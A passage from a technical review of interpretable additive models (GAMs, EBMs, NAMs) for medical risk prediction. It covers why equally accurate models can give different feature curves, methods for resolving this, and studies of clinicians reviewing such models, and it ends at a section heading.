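A GAM computes a patient's risk by adding up the heights of its curves, so the curves describe the computation exactly. But a different set of curves can often leave every patient's predicted risk unchanged. The plots are then still accurate, but a reader who concludes from them that high creatinine is dangerous, or harmless, may be relying on which set the fitting program happened to produce.

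Centring removes one such choice, the height of each curve, and *DNAMite* (2024) applies it to an additive survival model. But centring doesn't help when features are closely related or the model has pair terms.

### When one blood test can stand in for another

Suppose every patient in a hospital has a BUN exactly 15 times their creatinine, with both in mg/dL. Every curve in the table's three models is a straight line.

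| Model | Log odds per unit of BUN | Log odds per unit of creatinine | Total when creatinine rises by 1 and BUN by 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.02 | +0.30 | +0.60 |
| B | +0.04 | 0 | +0.60 |
| C | +0.06 | −0.30 | +0.60 |

All three models agree on the risk of every patient in the hospital, so no accuracy test on these patients could show which model is right. But a doctor would conclude from model A that both tests matter, and from model B that only BUN does. In model C, high creatinine seems to protect patients.

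In general, if x₂ = h(x₁), then for any number c

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) = [f₁(x₁) + c·h(x₁)] + [f₂(x₂) − c·x₂]

because the amount added to one curve equals the amount subtracted from the other. Statisticians call this concurvity. It occurs when a sum of other features' curves can reproduce, or nearly reproduce, one feature's curve.

A table of ordinary correlations can miss concurvity. Body temperature and its distance from 37 °C may have a correlation of zero, yet a V-shaped temperature curve reproduces the second feature exactly. Concurvity can also involve three features. A dataset with height, weight and body mass index always has it, because log(BMI) = log(weight) − 2·log(height). So does a dataset that lists the total Glasgow Coma Score, a measure of consciousness, alongside its three parts. The parts are also correlated with each other, and Ketenci and colleagues cite a study in which this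 correlation made a GAM's curves for them hard to interpret clinically.

BUN and creatinine don't always rise and fall together in real patients. Dehydration, for example, raises BUN more. Patients whose two values diverge make it possible to separate each test's contribution to risk, but there may be few of them. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes features that determine each other in the whole population from features that are hard to separate only because the sample is too small. In the first case, no amount of data can identify the curves. In the second, more patients may help, and more flexible curves need more of them. In a linear model with two features whose correlation is r, the variance of each weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be with uncorrelated features. At r = 0.95, an equally precise estimate takes about ten times as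 many patients.

Concurvity can affect predictions too, because the three models agree only on patients like those the hospital has seen. A patient with a bleeding stomach might have a BUN of 60 and a creatinine of 1. Compared with a BUN of 15 at the same creatinine, this adds 0.9 to the log odds in model A, 1.8 in B and 2.7 in C. If the risk at a BUN of 15 is 10%, the models predict 21%, 40% and 62% for this patient.

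When features are independent, centring is enough to make the curves of a plain GAM unique. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) compares four ways of fitting additive models and finds that their curves nearly coincide, although some methods produce steps and others smooth lines. It concludes that if two methods give different curves where data are plentiful, at least one has not finished fitting. That rule is reliable only when the features are not strongly correlated.

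### A penalty on curves that move together

Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, add a penalty to the training of NAMs and similar models. Training minimises

error + λ × average of |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))| over all pairs of features

The correlation compares the heights of two curves across the same patients. The BUN and creatinine curves have a correlation of +1 in model A and −1 in model C, so both models get the full penalty. Model B gets no penalty because its creatinine curve is flat.

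The researchers tested the penalty on two features, only one of which determined the outcome. The penalised NAMs usually relied on the correct feature when the two had a correlation of 0.9, but could rely on either when they were identical. In a harder simulation with seven features, the penalty cut the average correlation between curves from 0.22 to 0.03, while R² fell from 80.8% to 79.3%. The three features that affected the outcome ranked as the most important, but one irrelevant feature had an importance of 0.070, not far below the lowest of those three, at 0.088.

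Siems and colleagues trained 60 NAMs with the penalty and 60 without it on Californian house prices. The curves for a district's population and its number of households largely cancelled each other out without the penalty, and both were close to flat with it. The penalty reduced the average correlation between curves from about 0.2 to 0.05 but raised the typical prediction error by about 10%. They also report that a small or moderate penalty reduces accuracy only slightly on MIMIC-II, MIMIC-III and the SUPPORT data. The penalty adds little computing.

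The penalised curves are tidier but still not unique. Siems and colleagues prove that uncorrelated curves cannot cancel each other out, but several sets of uncorrelated curves may fit equally well. In the house-price models, the importance of longitude and latitude fell into two clusters, depending on which one the model relied on more after a given training run. A hospital that retrained its model every year might get a steep curve for BUN and a flat one for creatinine one year, and the reverse the next.

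*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* calls this choice arbitrary and adds that uncorrelated curves can still depend on each other. Correlation detects only straight-line relationships, so a rising line and a symmetrical U have zero correlation. If BUN and creatinine were interchangeable, a model could put the rising part of the kidney effect in one curve and the U-shaped part in the other without any penalty. Neither curve would then show how failing kidneys affect a patient's risk.

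Other methods assign the effect differently, so a reader needs to know which one produced the plot. With feature dropout, BUN and creatinine would share the effect, while with the separate training that Ketenci and colleagues use, each feature's curve would show all of it.

### Dividing up an interaction

Pair terms create a second kind of freedom, which remains even with independent features and unlimited data. Suppose a model adds 1 to the log odds of patients who are both old and feverish, and nothing for anyone else. With x₁ = 1 for old patients and x₂ = 1 for those with a fever, it adds x₁·x₂. A GA2M can store this in many ways, including these three:

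| Version | Being old adds | Having a fever adds | Pair term adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 for patients with both |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 for old patients without a fever |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 for patients with either or both |

The three versions make identical predictions for every possible patient, unlike models A, B and C. Yet the age plot is flat in version 1 and has a step of 1 in the other two. The heat map makes the combination look dangerous in version 1 and makes either feature look protective in version 3.

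A method called the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) makes the division unique by putting as much as possible into the single-feature terms. Its rule is that each row and each column of a heat map must average zero over the patients. If a share p of patients are old, a share q have a fever, and the two are independent, the result is

x₁x₂ = pq + q(x₁ − p) + p(x₂ − q) + (x₁ − p)(x₂ − q)

The four parts are the constant, the age term, the fever term and the pair term. The step in the age plot is q, the share of patients with a fever. Being old adds 1 for those patients and nothing for the rest, so on average it adds q.

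The table applies this formula in two hospitals that use the same model.

| | Each feature in half of patients | Each feature in one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Step for being old | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Step for having a fever | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Pair term, both features | +0.25 | +0.81 |
| Pair term, one feature | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| Pair term, neither | +0.25 | +0.01 |

Age appears to matter five times as much in one hospital as in the other, although every patient would get the same prediction in both. Each plot correctly shows the average effect of age among that hospital's patients, so a doctor can't apply one hospital's curve to the other as if it described ageing in general.

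The patient mix also affects how well a GAM without pairwise terms would perform. Single-feature terms account for two-thirds of the variation in x₁·x₂ in the first hospital but only 18% in the second.

### Purifying a fitted model

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, convert a fitted tree-based model to this form without changing any prediction. Starting from version 1 in the hospital where half the patients have each feature, the method works like this:

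1. Average each row of the heat map, weighting each cell by its share of patients. The row for young patients averages 0, and the row for old patients averages 0.5.
2. Subtract these averages from the heat map and add them to the age curve. The row for old patients now contains −0.5 without a fever and +0.5 with one.
3. Do the same with the columns, which average −0.25 and +0.25, and add those amounts to the fever curve.
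4. Repeat until every row and column averages zero. In this example they already do, with +0.25 for patients who have both features or neither and −0.25 for the others.
5. Centre the curves and add what is left over to the constant.

When features are correlated, correcting the columns can undo corrections to the rows, so the program has to alternate between the two. Lengerich and colleagues prove that this process converges quickly, and in their tests the first round made almost all of the correction.

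They applied the method to models that predict death in MIMIC-III. An EBM fits its single-feature curves before its pairs, so purification should have little to move from the pairs into the curves. The EBM's age curve hardly changed, but its BUN curve changed noticeably because BUN was in many pairs. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals. Since purification doesn't change predictions, that noise was already in the pairs' heat maps.

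The user has to choose the weights in step 1. Lengerich and colleagues tried weights based on the observed patients, equal weights for all cells, and a mixture of the two. The choice affected the shape of the curve around a BUN of 50. They argue that the true distribution of patients is the right one, but nobody knows it exactly, and it differs between hospitals. Equal weights would be the same everywhere, but they count combinations of values that no patient has. Two hospitals that want to compare their plots could agree on one reference population and purify both models with it.

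Purification cannot resolve the disagreement between models A, B and C, because they have no pair terms to purify. It also does not show how much of one patient's risk comes from age, because a pair term belongs to two features at once. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* makes this criticism of GA2Ms. Its own models give each patient one curve value per feature, but the paper does not establish whether those curves are unique.

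### Where SHAP and GAMs meet

Getting one number per feature from a GA2M requires dividing each pair term between its two features. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that SHAP divides every interaction equally among its features. A feature's SHAP value is therefore its own term plus half of each pair term that includes it, a third of each three-feature term, and so on.

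This explains the SHAP values of the earlier black box, which added 2 for patients who were both old and feverish when half the patients had each feature. Its single-feature terms and its pair term are each ±0.5. The SHAP value for age is therefore 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 for an old patient with a fever and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for an old patient without one.

Any model, including a deep network, can be written as a sum of such terms if interactions of every size are allowed. A plain GAM has no interactions for SHAP to divide among features, so its SHAP values are the heights of its centred curves. Bordt and von Luxburg used standard SHAP software to check this on an EBM, and the values lay almost exactly on the curve.

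Rudin's objection that a post hoc explanation must differ from the model therefore fails for SHAP applied to a plain GAM. Interactions matter more to the difference between a glass box and a black box than whether the explanation came before or after training. An analyst can partly test for interactions by plotting one feature's SHAP values for many patients. The points fall on a single curve if the model is additive, so scatter indicates interactions.

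A black box's SHAP values do not show what those interactions are. Different models can have the same SHAP values, and a feature can have a value of zero because several of its interactions cancel out. When Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover the separate terms, they could estimate a three-feature interaction precisely, but a seven-feature interaction would have required an impractical number of samples.

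SHAP does not resolve concurvity either. It must fill in values for features it treats as unknown, commonly in one of two ways. Interventional SHAP draws these values from the whole population. It reproduces a plain GAM's curves even when features are correlated, so it would explain models A, B and C in three different ways. Observational SHAP draws the values from patients who match on the known features, and it recovers the curves only if the features are independent. It would split the effect equally between BUN and creatinine for all three kidney models, including model B, which does not use creatinine.

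### Which questions a computer can answer quickly

Even when the curves are unique, reading them is not enough to answer some questions about a prediction. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) worked out which of these questions a computer can answer efficiently. In the table, "easy" means the computing time grows modestly with the size of the model. "Hard" means every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

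| Question about a yes-or-no decision | Few possible values per feature | Continuous values, spline curves | Continuous values, NAM curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| How few features would have to change to reverse it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What are the SHAP values of the score behind it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What are the SHAP values of the decision itself? | Hard | Hard | Hard |
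| What share of all feature combinations would keep it? | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Can a given feature ever affect any decision? | Hard | Easy | Hard |

The first question is easy to answer if a program can find the lowest point of each curve. Suppose an alarm sounds when the log odds are at least 0, and the model's constant is −0.9. A patient's age contributes +1.5, lactate +1.0 and fever +0.4, so the log odds are 2.0. The lowest possible contributions are −0.5 for age, −0.3 for lactate and −0.2 for fever, so changing these features could lower the log odds by at most 2.0, 1.3 and 0.6 respectively. The program lets the features vary one at a time, starting with the one that could lower the log odds least. If fever and lactate both vary, the log odds fall by at most 1.9, to 0.1, so the patient's age alone guarantees the alarm.

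The share of combinations that keep the alarm on is harder to find because the program has to count them, and 46 yes-or-no features have about 70 trillion combinations. Rounding makes the count manageable. If the program rounds each contribution to the nearest 0.01 and totals stay between −10 and 10, it can add one feature at a time and track only how many combinations reach each of about 2,000 totals.

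Bassan and colleagues put EBMs with continuous inputs in the same class as NAMs, but this should not worry anyone using an EBM. If the trees for one feature make 1,000 cuts in total, their sum has at most 1,001 steps, and a program can check them all. An EBM also sorts each feature into bins before fitting, so in practice it belongs in the first column. Bassan and colleagues recommend such binning to make hard questions easy.

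Additivity helps most when features have few possible values. The first three questions are then easy for a GAM but hard for an ordinary neural network or tree ensemble. With continuous inputs, a NAM has a clear theoretical advantage over an ordinary network only on the first question, because a neural network produces each of its curves and the lowest point of such a curve may be hard to find.

### Guaranteed reasons from a NAM

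*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) answers the first question for NAMs with a verifier, a program that can prove that a network's output never falls below a given level over a range of inputs. The verifier narrows down the lowest value of each feature's curve until the features can be ranked by how far each could lower the score. This is fairly quick because each network is small and the verifier can work on all of them at once.

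A binary search then finds how many of the lowest-ranked features can vary freely with a guarantee that the decision won't change. With 30 features, this takes about five checks of the whole model. For an ordinary network, finding the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision could require checking all of the roughly one billion subsets.

The method found sets averaging 4.0 features on a breast cancer dataset, 3.8 on a credit dataset and 5.6 on FICO's credit dataset. The best averages from earlier methods, which do not guarantee the smallest set, were 16.3, 3.8 and 9.5. The new method took 36 seconds per explanation on the cancer data, while the earlier ones took more than ten minutes. On the FICO data, it took 318 seconds, compared with 146 for the fastest earlier method.

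When Bassan and colleagues replaced each proof with a check of 1,000 evenly spaced samples, explanations on the credit datasets took only five to seven seconds, but the verifier could confirm only 31% and 25% of them. The researchers attribute the failures to dips between the samples, which a plotted NAM curve could also miss. But some of the checks covered many features at once, for which 1,000 samples are very few, so these failure rates do not show how often a plot of one curve would miss a dip.

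The proofs also apply only when the other features stay within a set distance of the patient's actual values, so a decision "guaranteed" by age and lactate might still change if the patient's temperature were very different.

An EBM without pair terms needs no verifier, since a program can read each curve's lowest point from the lookup table. Neither paper covers pair terms, which make the problem harder. If BUN appears in one heat map with glucose and in another with sodium, the two maps may reach their lowest points at different BUN values, which no patient can have at once. The program therefore can't add up the minimums, and finding the lowest possible total of many overlapping heat maps is a hard problem in general.

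## Experiments in which equally accurate additive models disagree

Different sets of curves can give the same predictions, so a hospital's plots may depend on the software it chose. To test how much, Chang and colleagues fitted nine kinds of GAM to the same data and compared the curves.

### Nine programs and ten datasets

Six of the ten datasets are medical: the pneumonia records, MIMIC-II, MIMIC-III, SUPPORT, and smaller sets on heart disease and breast cancer. The researchers tuned each program separately so that none would do badly just because of poor settings, and they repeated every fit on five random splits of each dataset.

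Four of the programs use boosted trees that each use only one feature. Two of these are the ordinary EBM, which cycles through the features, and its greedy version. The other two are versions of XGBoost, which becomes a GAM if its trees are "stumps" with a single cut. One is greedy and the other picks features at random. The remaining five programs are a spline GAM, the fused lasso additive model (FLAM), logistic regression, and two cruder methods that sort each feature's values into bins before running a logistic regression.

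The EBM, greedy XGBoost stumps, splines and FLAM had average AUROCs within 0.002 of each other, so accuracy gives almost no reason to choose one over another. Their curves can still differ a lot. In the COMPAS records of defendants in Florida, the spline's predicted risk of reoffending rises strongly with the length of a defendant's stay, while FLAM's doesn't change with it.

Someone who fits only one of these models sees only one of the two plots and has no hint that the other exists. According to Chang and colleagues, most applied studies that use GAMs to discover patterns, in medicine and elsewhere, try only one program, usually one that fits splines.

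### A race effect that depends on the program

On the COMPAS data, the ordinary EBM shows an effect of race on predicted risk, and the greedy version shows almost none. Someone reading the greedy model could conclude that the data contain no racial pattern, but the model may have captured the pattern through features correlated with race.

Chang and colleagues compared the two models' losses in each racial group. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better.

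| Group | People | EBM | Greedy EBM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | +0.5% |
| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | 0.595 | +0.7% |
| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.0% |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | +6.5% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.3% |

The paper concludes that sparse models, which rely on few features, can be unfair to small groups. The 6.5% increase in loss among Asian defendants is weak evidence for this. If the predicted risk for one person who reoffended fell from 50% in the first model to 20% in the second, that person's loss would rise by 0.92. Averaged over the 31 Asian defendants, this is 0.030, the whole difference in the table. A random 15% test set contains only about five Asian defendants, and the paper gives no error bars for these losses. The greedy model did better among the 11 Native Americans.

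Removing race from the ordinary EBM raised the loss for Asian defendants by 6.1% and the overall loss by only 0.1%. This suggests that the missing race curve caused the difference, but this second test used the same 31 people.

The Adult dataset, used to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, has larger minority groups. Removing race from the EBM raised the loss by 0.15% overall, but by 5.6% for 311 Native Americans and 1.0% for 271 people in the category "other". The greedy EBM's loss for "other" was 19% higher than the ordinary EBM's, but its overall loss was also 5.3% higher, so the two models were not equally good despite their similar AUROCs (0.928 and 0.930).

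I expect the same in medicine for a rare disease. If 30 patients in a large dataset have it, a program can leave the disease's curve flat and lose almost no measured accuracy, while predicting badly for those 30.

 Chang and colleagues raise this danger too, and it counts against Rudin's advice to prefer sparse models.

The sparsity measure strips each fitted model down to its constant and adds its curves back one at a time, starting with the most useful. A model is sparse if a few curves restore nearly all its accuracy. On a scale where 0 is extremely sparse and about 50 is dense, the EBM averaged 20.4 and its greedy version 16.2. The gap was wider on the pneumonia data, where they scored 29.7 and 20.6.

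Density has a cost for readers, because cycling gives every feature at least one term, as *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) points out.

### Recovering a known answer

With real patients, nobody knows the true curves. Chang and colleagues therefore made datasets in which they did:

1. Take the features of real patients and fit a GAM to the real outcomes.
2. Treat that GAM's curves as the truth, and use them to generate new outcomes.
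3. Fit each program to the new outcomes and measure how far its curves are from the true ones.

The experiment was repeated with outcomes generated by five different models: an EBM, XGBoost stumps, splines, FLAM and logistic regression. Methods usually did best on outcomes from their own kind of model. Splines recovered a smooth blood-pressure curve well but fitted FLAM's stepped curve poorly. The tree-based methods produced abrupt jumps in the smooth curve.

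For each of the five sources, the program closest to the truth scored 100 and the one furthest from it scored 0. The researchers then rated each program by its lowest score across the sources, because a hospital doesn't know which kind of truth underlies its data.

| Dataset | FLAM | XGBoost stumps | EBM | Splines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 22.9 | 30.3 | 0 | 13.3 |
| Customer churn | 20.3 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 0 |
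| Heart disease | 86.9 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 69.7 |
| MIMIC-II | 62.9 | 73.9 | 61.2 | 72.7 |
| MIMIC-III | 65.2 | 70.1 | 45.3 | 51.2 |
| Pneumonia | 64.4 | 60.2 | 40.0 | 3.6 |
| Average | 53.8 | 52.2 | 38.1 | 35.1 |

These scores are relative, so a score of 53.8 doesn't mean that 53.8% of a curve is right. The EBM's 0 on breast cancer means only that it was the furthest from the truth for at least one source. The greedy EBM averaged 22.8.

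The EBM has a higher average than splines only because splines scored so low on pneumonia. Splines scored higher than the EBM on four of the six datasets, and without pneumonia their average would be 41.4, compared with 37.7 for the EBM.

### The case for trees

Chang and colleagues nevertheless recommend tree-based GAMs as the most trustworthy. They ranked five programs on six properties and summed the ranks, so lower totals are better. The totals were 12.5 for the EBM, 13 for XGBoost stumps, 17 for FLAM, 22 for splines and 25.5 for logistic regression.

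The EBM's narrow win depends on the choice of measures. It tied for third on both direct measures of fidelity, which were the simulation and an estimate of each program's systematic error on real data. It came first in density, which helps someone looking for hidden bias but not someone who wants a short model. Without density, the totals would be 9 for XGBoost stumps, 11.5 for the EBM and 12 for FLAM. Trees also ranked best for detecting anomalies, partly because they showed blood-pressure dips that, judging by the simulation, may be artifacts.

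A better argument against splines comes from 30 simulated datasets, on which the researchers compared each program's rank for accuracy with its rank for fidelity. Splines ranked an average of 1.22 places lower for fidelity than for accuracy, compared with 0.47 places for the EBM. Good accuracy is therefore a less reliable sign of good curves for a spline GAM than for the EBM, especially if the true curves have jumps.

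Caruana, a co-author of the study, helped develop EBMs and works at Microsoft Research, where the study began as an internship project. However, the paper publishes the scores on which the EBM ranks behind FLAM and XGBoost stumps, so readers can check the recommendation against them. On these results, XGBoost stumps merit the recommendation at least as much as the EBM does, and FLAM is a serious alternative for anyone mainly interested in recovering the true curves.

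The current EBM also differs from both versions in the study, because its defaults changed in 2024. According to a reply explaining the change in the GitHub thread *Some hyperparameter questions*, pure cycling tended to overfit some features and underfit others, and some of the jaggedness in EBM plots appeared to come from overfitting late in training. The current default may therefore produce fewer false jumps, but we can't tell from the 2021 scores, which predate the change.

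### Mapping the whole set of good models

Fitting models with nine programs gives at most nine versions of a curve. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, try to describe every good version. They use GAMs with step-shaped curves and define a good model as one whose loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by no more than a chosen amount, usually 1%. The loss includes penalties for tall curves and for many steps.

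If the positions of the steps are fixed, a model is just a list of step heights, ω. The good models then form a region that is close to an ellipsoid:

(ω − c)ᵀ Q (ω − c) ≤ 1

Here c is the centre of the ellipsoid, and the matrix Q describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction. The ellipsoid is long in directions where the curves can change a lot with little increase in loss. For two features with straight-line effects and a correlation of 0.95, the weights can move about six times as far in opposite directions as in the same direction before the loss rises by the same amount.

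On MIMIC-II, models drawn at random from the ellipsoid had an average test AUROC of 0.802, compared with 0.803 for the best model. For each feature, the researchers also found the smallest and largest average contribution that any model in the set of good models gives it, a range that a single fitted model cannot show. The PF ratio, the Glasgow Coma Score and age had relatively high minimums, so every good model of this kind must use them.

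The PF-ratio curve also dips suddenly near 330. Of 10,000 sampled models, 7,012 had a downward jump there, and some of the others had an upward one. The bin at the dip contains three of the 24,508 patients (about 0.012%), so its height hardly affects the loss.

Zhong and colleagues link this dip to the missing values that had been filled in with 332. But the dip's bin has only three patients, too few to include that large group, so it is probably a narrow bin next to the one containing 332. The upward jumps are therefore no reason to doubt the drop at 332 that other researchers found.

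The sampling gives every model in the ellipsoid the same weight, including those that barely qualify, so finding a dip in 7,012 of 10,000 sampled models does not mean there is a 70% chance that the dip is real. With 40 step heights, more than half of the ellipsoid's volume lies in the outermost 2% of its radius, so most sampled models are close to the permitted limit.

### Choosing a curve because it looks right

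Users of Zhong and colleagues' program can draw a curve, and the program finds the good model closest to it. One way of removing the jump in the PF ratio curve gave a model inside the set, but another gave a model outside it, and the closest good model kept a small jump. The program could also make predicted risk fall steadily as the PF ratio rose, and rise steadily with bilirubin, a blood measure linked to liver disease, with only slight changes to the other curves.

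This is useful to a hospital that wants a sensible model without losing accuracy. But a curve may then be sensible only because the user asked for that shape. A paper that presents such a curve as a finding should report whether the data or the user determined its shape.

InterpretML's documentation also warns that if a user forces a curve to rise steadily during fitting, the program may compensate through a correlated feature and hide the violation. The documentation recommends correcting the curve after fitting instead.

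Equally accurate additive models can differ in the features they use as well as in the shapes of their curves. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* describes a simulation in which only features 1, 5 and 6 directly affect the outcome, but feature 5 is almost the square of feature 3. NAMs given features 1, 5 and 6 had a typical error of 0.528, and those given feature 3 instead of feature 5 had a typical error of 0.539. Each figure varied by about 0.01 between runs. The paper recommends showing experts several good models, because the experts may know which feature makes causal sense. According to the paper, a single model is adequate if the only aim is to automate a decision predictably.

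### Data on which the programs agree

Additive models fitted by different methods can also agree. In *The Quadrilateral Loss*, four fitting methods agreed closely on Californian house prices, a dataset with about 20,000 districts and only eight features. Even the complicated curves for latitude and longitude matched where there were many districts, and the methods diverged mainly at extreme values.

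Models can also agree because their methods share assumptions. Average rooms and average bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8 in these data, and the paper attributes part of the agreement to the methods' shared bias toward smooth curves.

Clinical datasets are often much smaller. The same paper tested the additive methods on three datasets of 303 to 768 patients and found too little data to rank them. On one, a boosted-tree model went from last place to first when the number of runs rose from three to ten. The paper did not compare the curves on these datasets, but a hospital with so few patients could not use accuracy to choose among the methods.

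### Checking a curve before relying on it

The usual check is to refit the same program on resampled patients. This catches bumps caused by a handful of people, but it understates how much the curves could vary. Zhong and colleagues fitted EBMs and logistic regressions to 2,000 random samples and found that the models were often too similar to cover the full set of good ones. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks, where retraining finds only the good models that the chosen training procedure can reach.

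*DNAMite* fits its survival model to several splits and plots a confidence interval for the average curve. This interval normally narrows as refits are added, even though the number of patients stays the same. The spread of the individual curves is more informative, and InterpretML stores the curve from every refit. Rerunning an EBM on the same data with the default random seed gives the same curves, so it does not show how much they vary.

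A more demanding check would combine several kinds of refit:

1. Fit a program with different assumptions, such as splines alongside an EBM, and fit the EBM with and without greedy steps.
2. Resample the patients and count how many refits show the dip or jump.
3. Fit smooth curves to the hospital's own data, generate outcomes from them, and refit the EBM. If the dip appears again, the program may have invented it.
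4. For closely related features, such as BUN and creatinine, compare their combined contribution as well as the separate curves.

Interpreting these results still requires judgement, because a method's failure to show a shape is evidence against that shape only if the method can fit it. Splines smooth over sudden changes, so their missing the drop at a PF ratio of 332 is little evidence against it. The blood-pressure dips are more doubtful, because FLAM can fit jumps and does not show them.

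A report on the model could then list which patterns appeared in every suitable fit, which appeared in only some, and how many patients' data support each one. It should also compare predictions for individual patients, since two models with the same AUROC can put the same person on opposite sides of a treatment cut-off. Patterns that appear in every suitable fit are unlikely to be accidents of fitting, but they can still be misleading, as the asthma effect was.

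## Studies of doctors and analysts reading the models

Noticing a misleading curve often requires medical knowledge. Several groups have tested how well people read these models. Two studies involved doctors and patient data. The others used data on incomes, flats, bicycle rentals or Titanic passengers.

### Twelve doctors and eight plots

Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) report the most direct test in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*. They recruited twelve doctors from the anaesthesia and intensive-care department of University Hospital Münster in Germany and explained GA2Ms to them in a ten-minute video. The doctors then reviewed plots from a model that uses the first 48 hours of intensive-care records in MIMIC-III to predict deaths in hospital.

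The model has 34 curves and 34 heat maps, and the doctors saw four of each. Half of the eight plots agreed with medical knowledge and half contradicted it. For each plot, the doctors read off the contribution for a given value, found a value that gives a stated contribution, and judged three to five statements. One statement was that a breathing rate of around 20 a minute carries the lowest risk.

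The doctors read values correctly 91% of the time, and most of their errors came from rounding or from reading the neighbouring step. They judged 83% of the statements correctly. Specialists scored 89%, doctors with a research background 82% and residents 78%. Guessing would get half the statements right, so if the doctors guessed whenever they didn't know an answer, they knew about two-thirds of the answers, though their median rating of their own understanding was "certain".

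None of the questions was about what a contribution means for a patient's chance of dying. The questionnaire gives contributions in base-10 log odds, but the paper converts the model's constant, −2.48, to a risk of 7.7%, which is correct only for natural logarithms. If the plots used natural logarithms too, a doctor who believed the label could have answered every question correctly and still thought that +0.3 doubles the odds of death, when it raises them by 35%.

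The doctors also decided whether each plot should stay in the model, and they hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors applied different standards. Some kept many plots and would have treated the predictions with caution, while others kept only plots that matched their medical knowledge. Two doctors could therefore read every plot correctly and still produce quite different models. The researchers had left out error bars and patient counts to keep the plots simple, but including them might have helped the doctors agree on which bumps to ignore.

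The doctors did about as well with heat maps as with curves, which is surprising, since Koike considers learned pair terms too irregular to interpret. But each question concerned a single plot. In the bicycle-rental study from *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, people had to combine the hour's curve with its heat maps to work out how the prediction changes with the hour. Even the 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert in machine learning got only 31% of these questions right, compared with 65% when they used separate curves for working days and days off. A doctor using a GA2M would likewise have to combine the BUN curve with its heat maps to work out what a patient's BUN adds to the risk.

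Making the Münster model small enough to review reduced its accuracy. A GA2M with 714 features had an AUROC of 0.872, about the same as the best neural network on the same task (0.870). The version with 34 features and 34 heat maps had an AUROC of 0.850.

### Four hours with a readmission model

Two years later, the same group had clinicians remove parts of a model. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (2022), Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues fitted an EBM to 15,589 intensive-care stays in Münster. It predicts whether a patient who moves to an ordinary ward will die or return to intensive or intermediate care within three days. One of these outcomes followed 5.7% of stays.

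A program selected the 80 most important of 1,423 curves and added five heat maps. Two senior physicians and the model's developer agreed on four kinds of problem to look for, then reviewed all 85 plots in four hours, about three minutes per plot.

| Problem | Plots with the problem | Plots removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces a disparity in care | 0 | 0 |
| Reflects how the data were recorded | 8 | 6 |
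| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Has no clear meaning | 17 | 10 |

Some plots had more than one problem, so the totals are 33 plots with problems and 18 removed. The team found at least a partial problem in most plots, but removed a plot only if the problem was clear and affected many patients.

Their clearest success concerned partial thromboplastin time (PTT), a measure of how long blood takes to clot. One curve gave a lower risk to patients whose highest PTT in the last three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. The team traced this to how the hospital measured PTT in heart-surgery patients before the procedure changed in 2019. The pattern would not hold for future patients, so the team removed all five PTT curves. They spotted the change in histograms, which do not require a GAM, but nobody had raised the problem before the review.

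Other decisions are harder to assess. The team removed all five heat maps because they could describe the patterns but not explain their clinical meaning. They kept the age curve despite an unexplained peak at 60. Another curve showed a raised risk when the haematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells, was between about 25% and 28.5%, but not immediately below that range. Doctors would expect risk to keep rising as the haematocrit falls. The paper's figure shows this curve as removed, but its table lists it as kept.

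| Model | AUROC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| EBM, all 1,423 curves | 0.652 | 0.151 |
| EBM, 80 curves | 0.681 | 0.130 |
| EBM, 80 curves and 5 heat maps | 0.646 | 0.113 |
| EBM after the review, 67 curves | 0.680 | 0.119 |
| Boosted trees, all features | 0.665 | 0.123 |

The clinicians' choices about curves had no measurable effect on accuracy. Removing 13 of the 80 curves left the AUROC unchanged and lowered the PR-AUC by 0.011, and both scores varied by about 0.02 between training runs. The paper's discussion credits the review with improving performance on held-out patients, but this is true only in comparison with the 85-plot model. The heat maps had made that model worse than the 80-curve version, and removing them alone would have reversed the loss.

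Removing suspect curves barely reduced performance here, which is encouraging for hospitals that want to do so. The result is weaker evidence that the removed curves were harmful. The held-out stays were the most recent, so they should include patients tested with the new PTT procedure, yet removing the PTT curves brought no visible improvement, although other removals may have hidden one.

The team also reviewed only the curves the program had selected. Faults in the other 1,343 curves could no longer affect predictions, but Hegselmann and colleagues point out that the selection might have dropped important confounders, which the team then could not have detected.

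### Data scientists and planted problems

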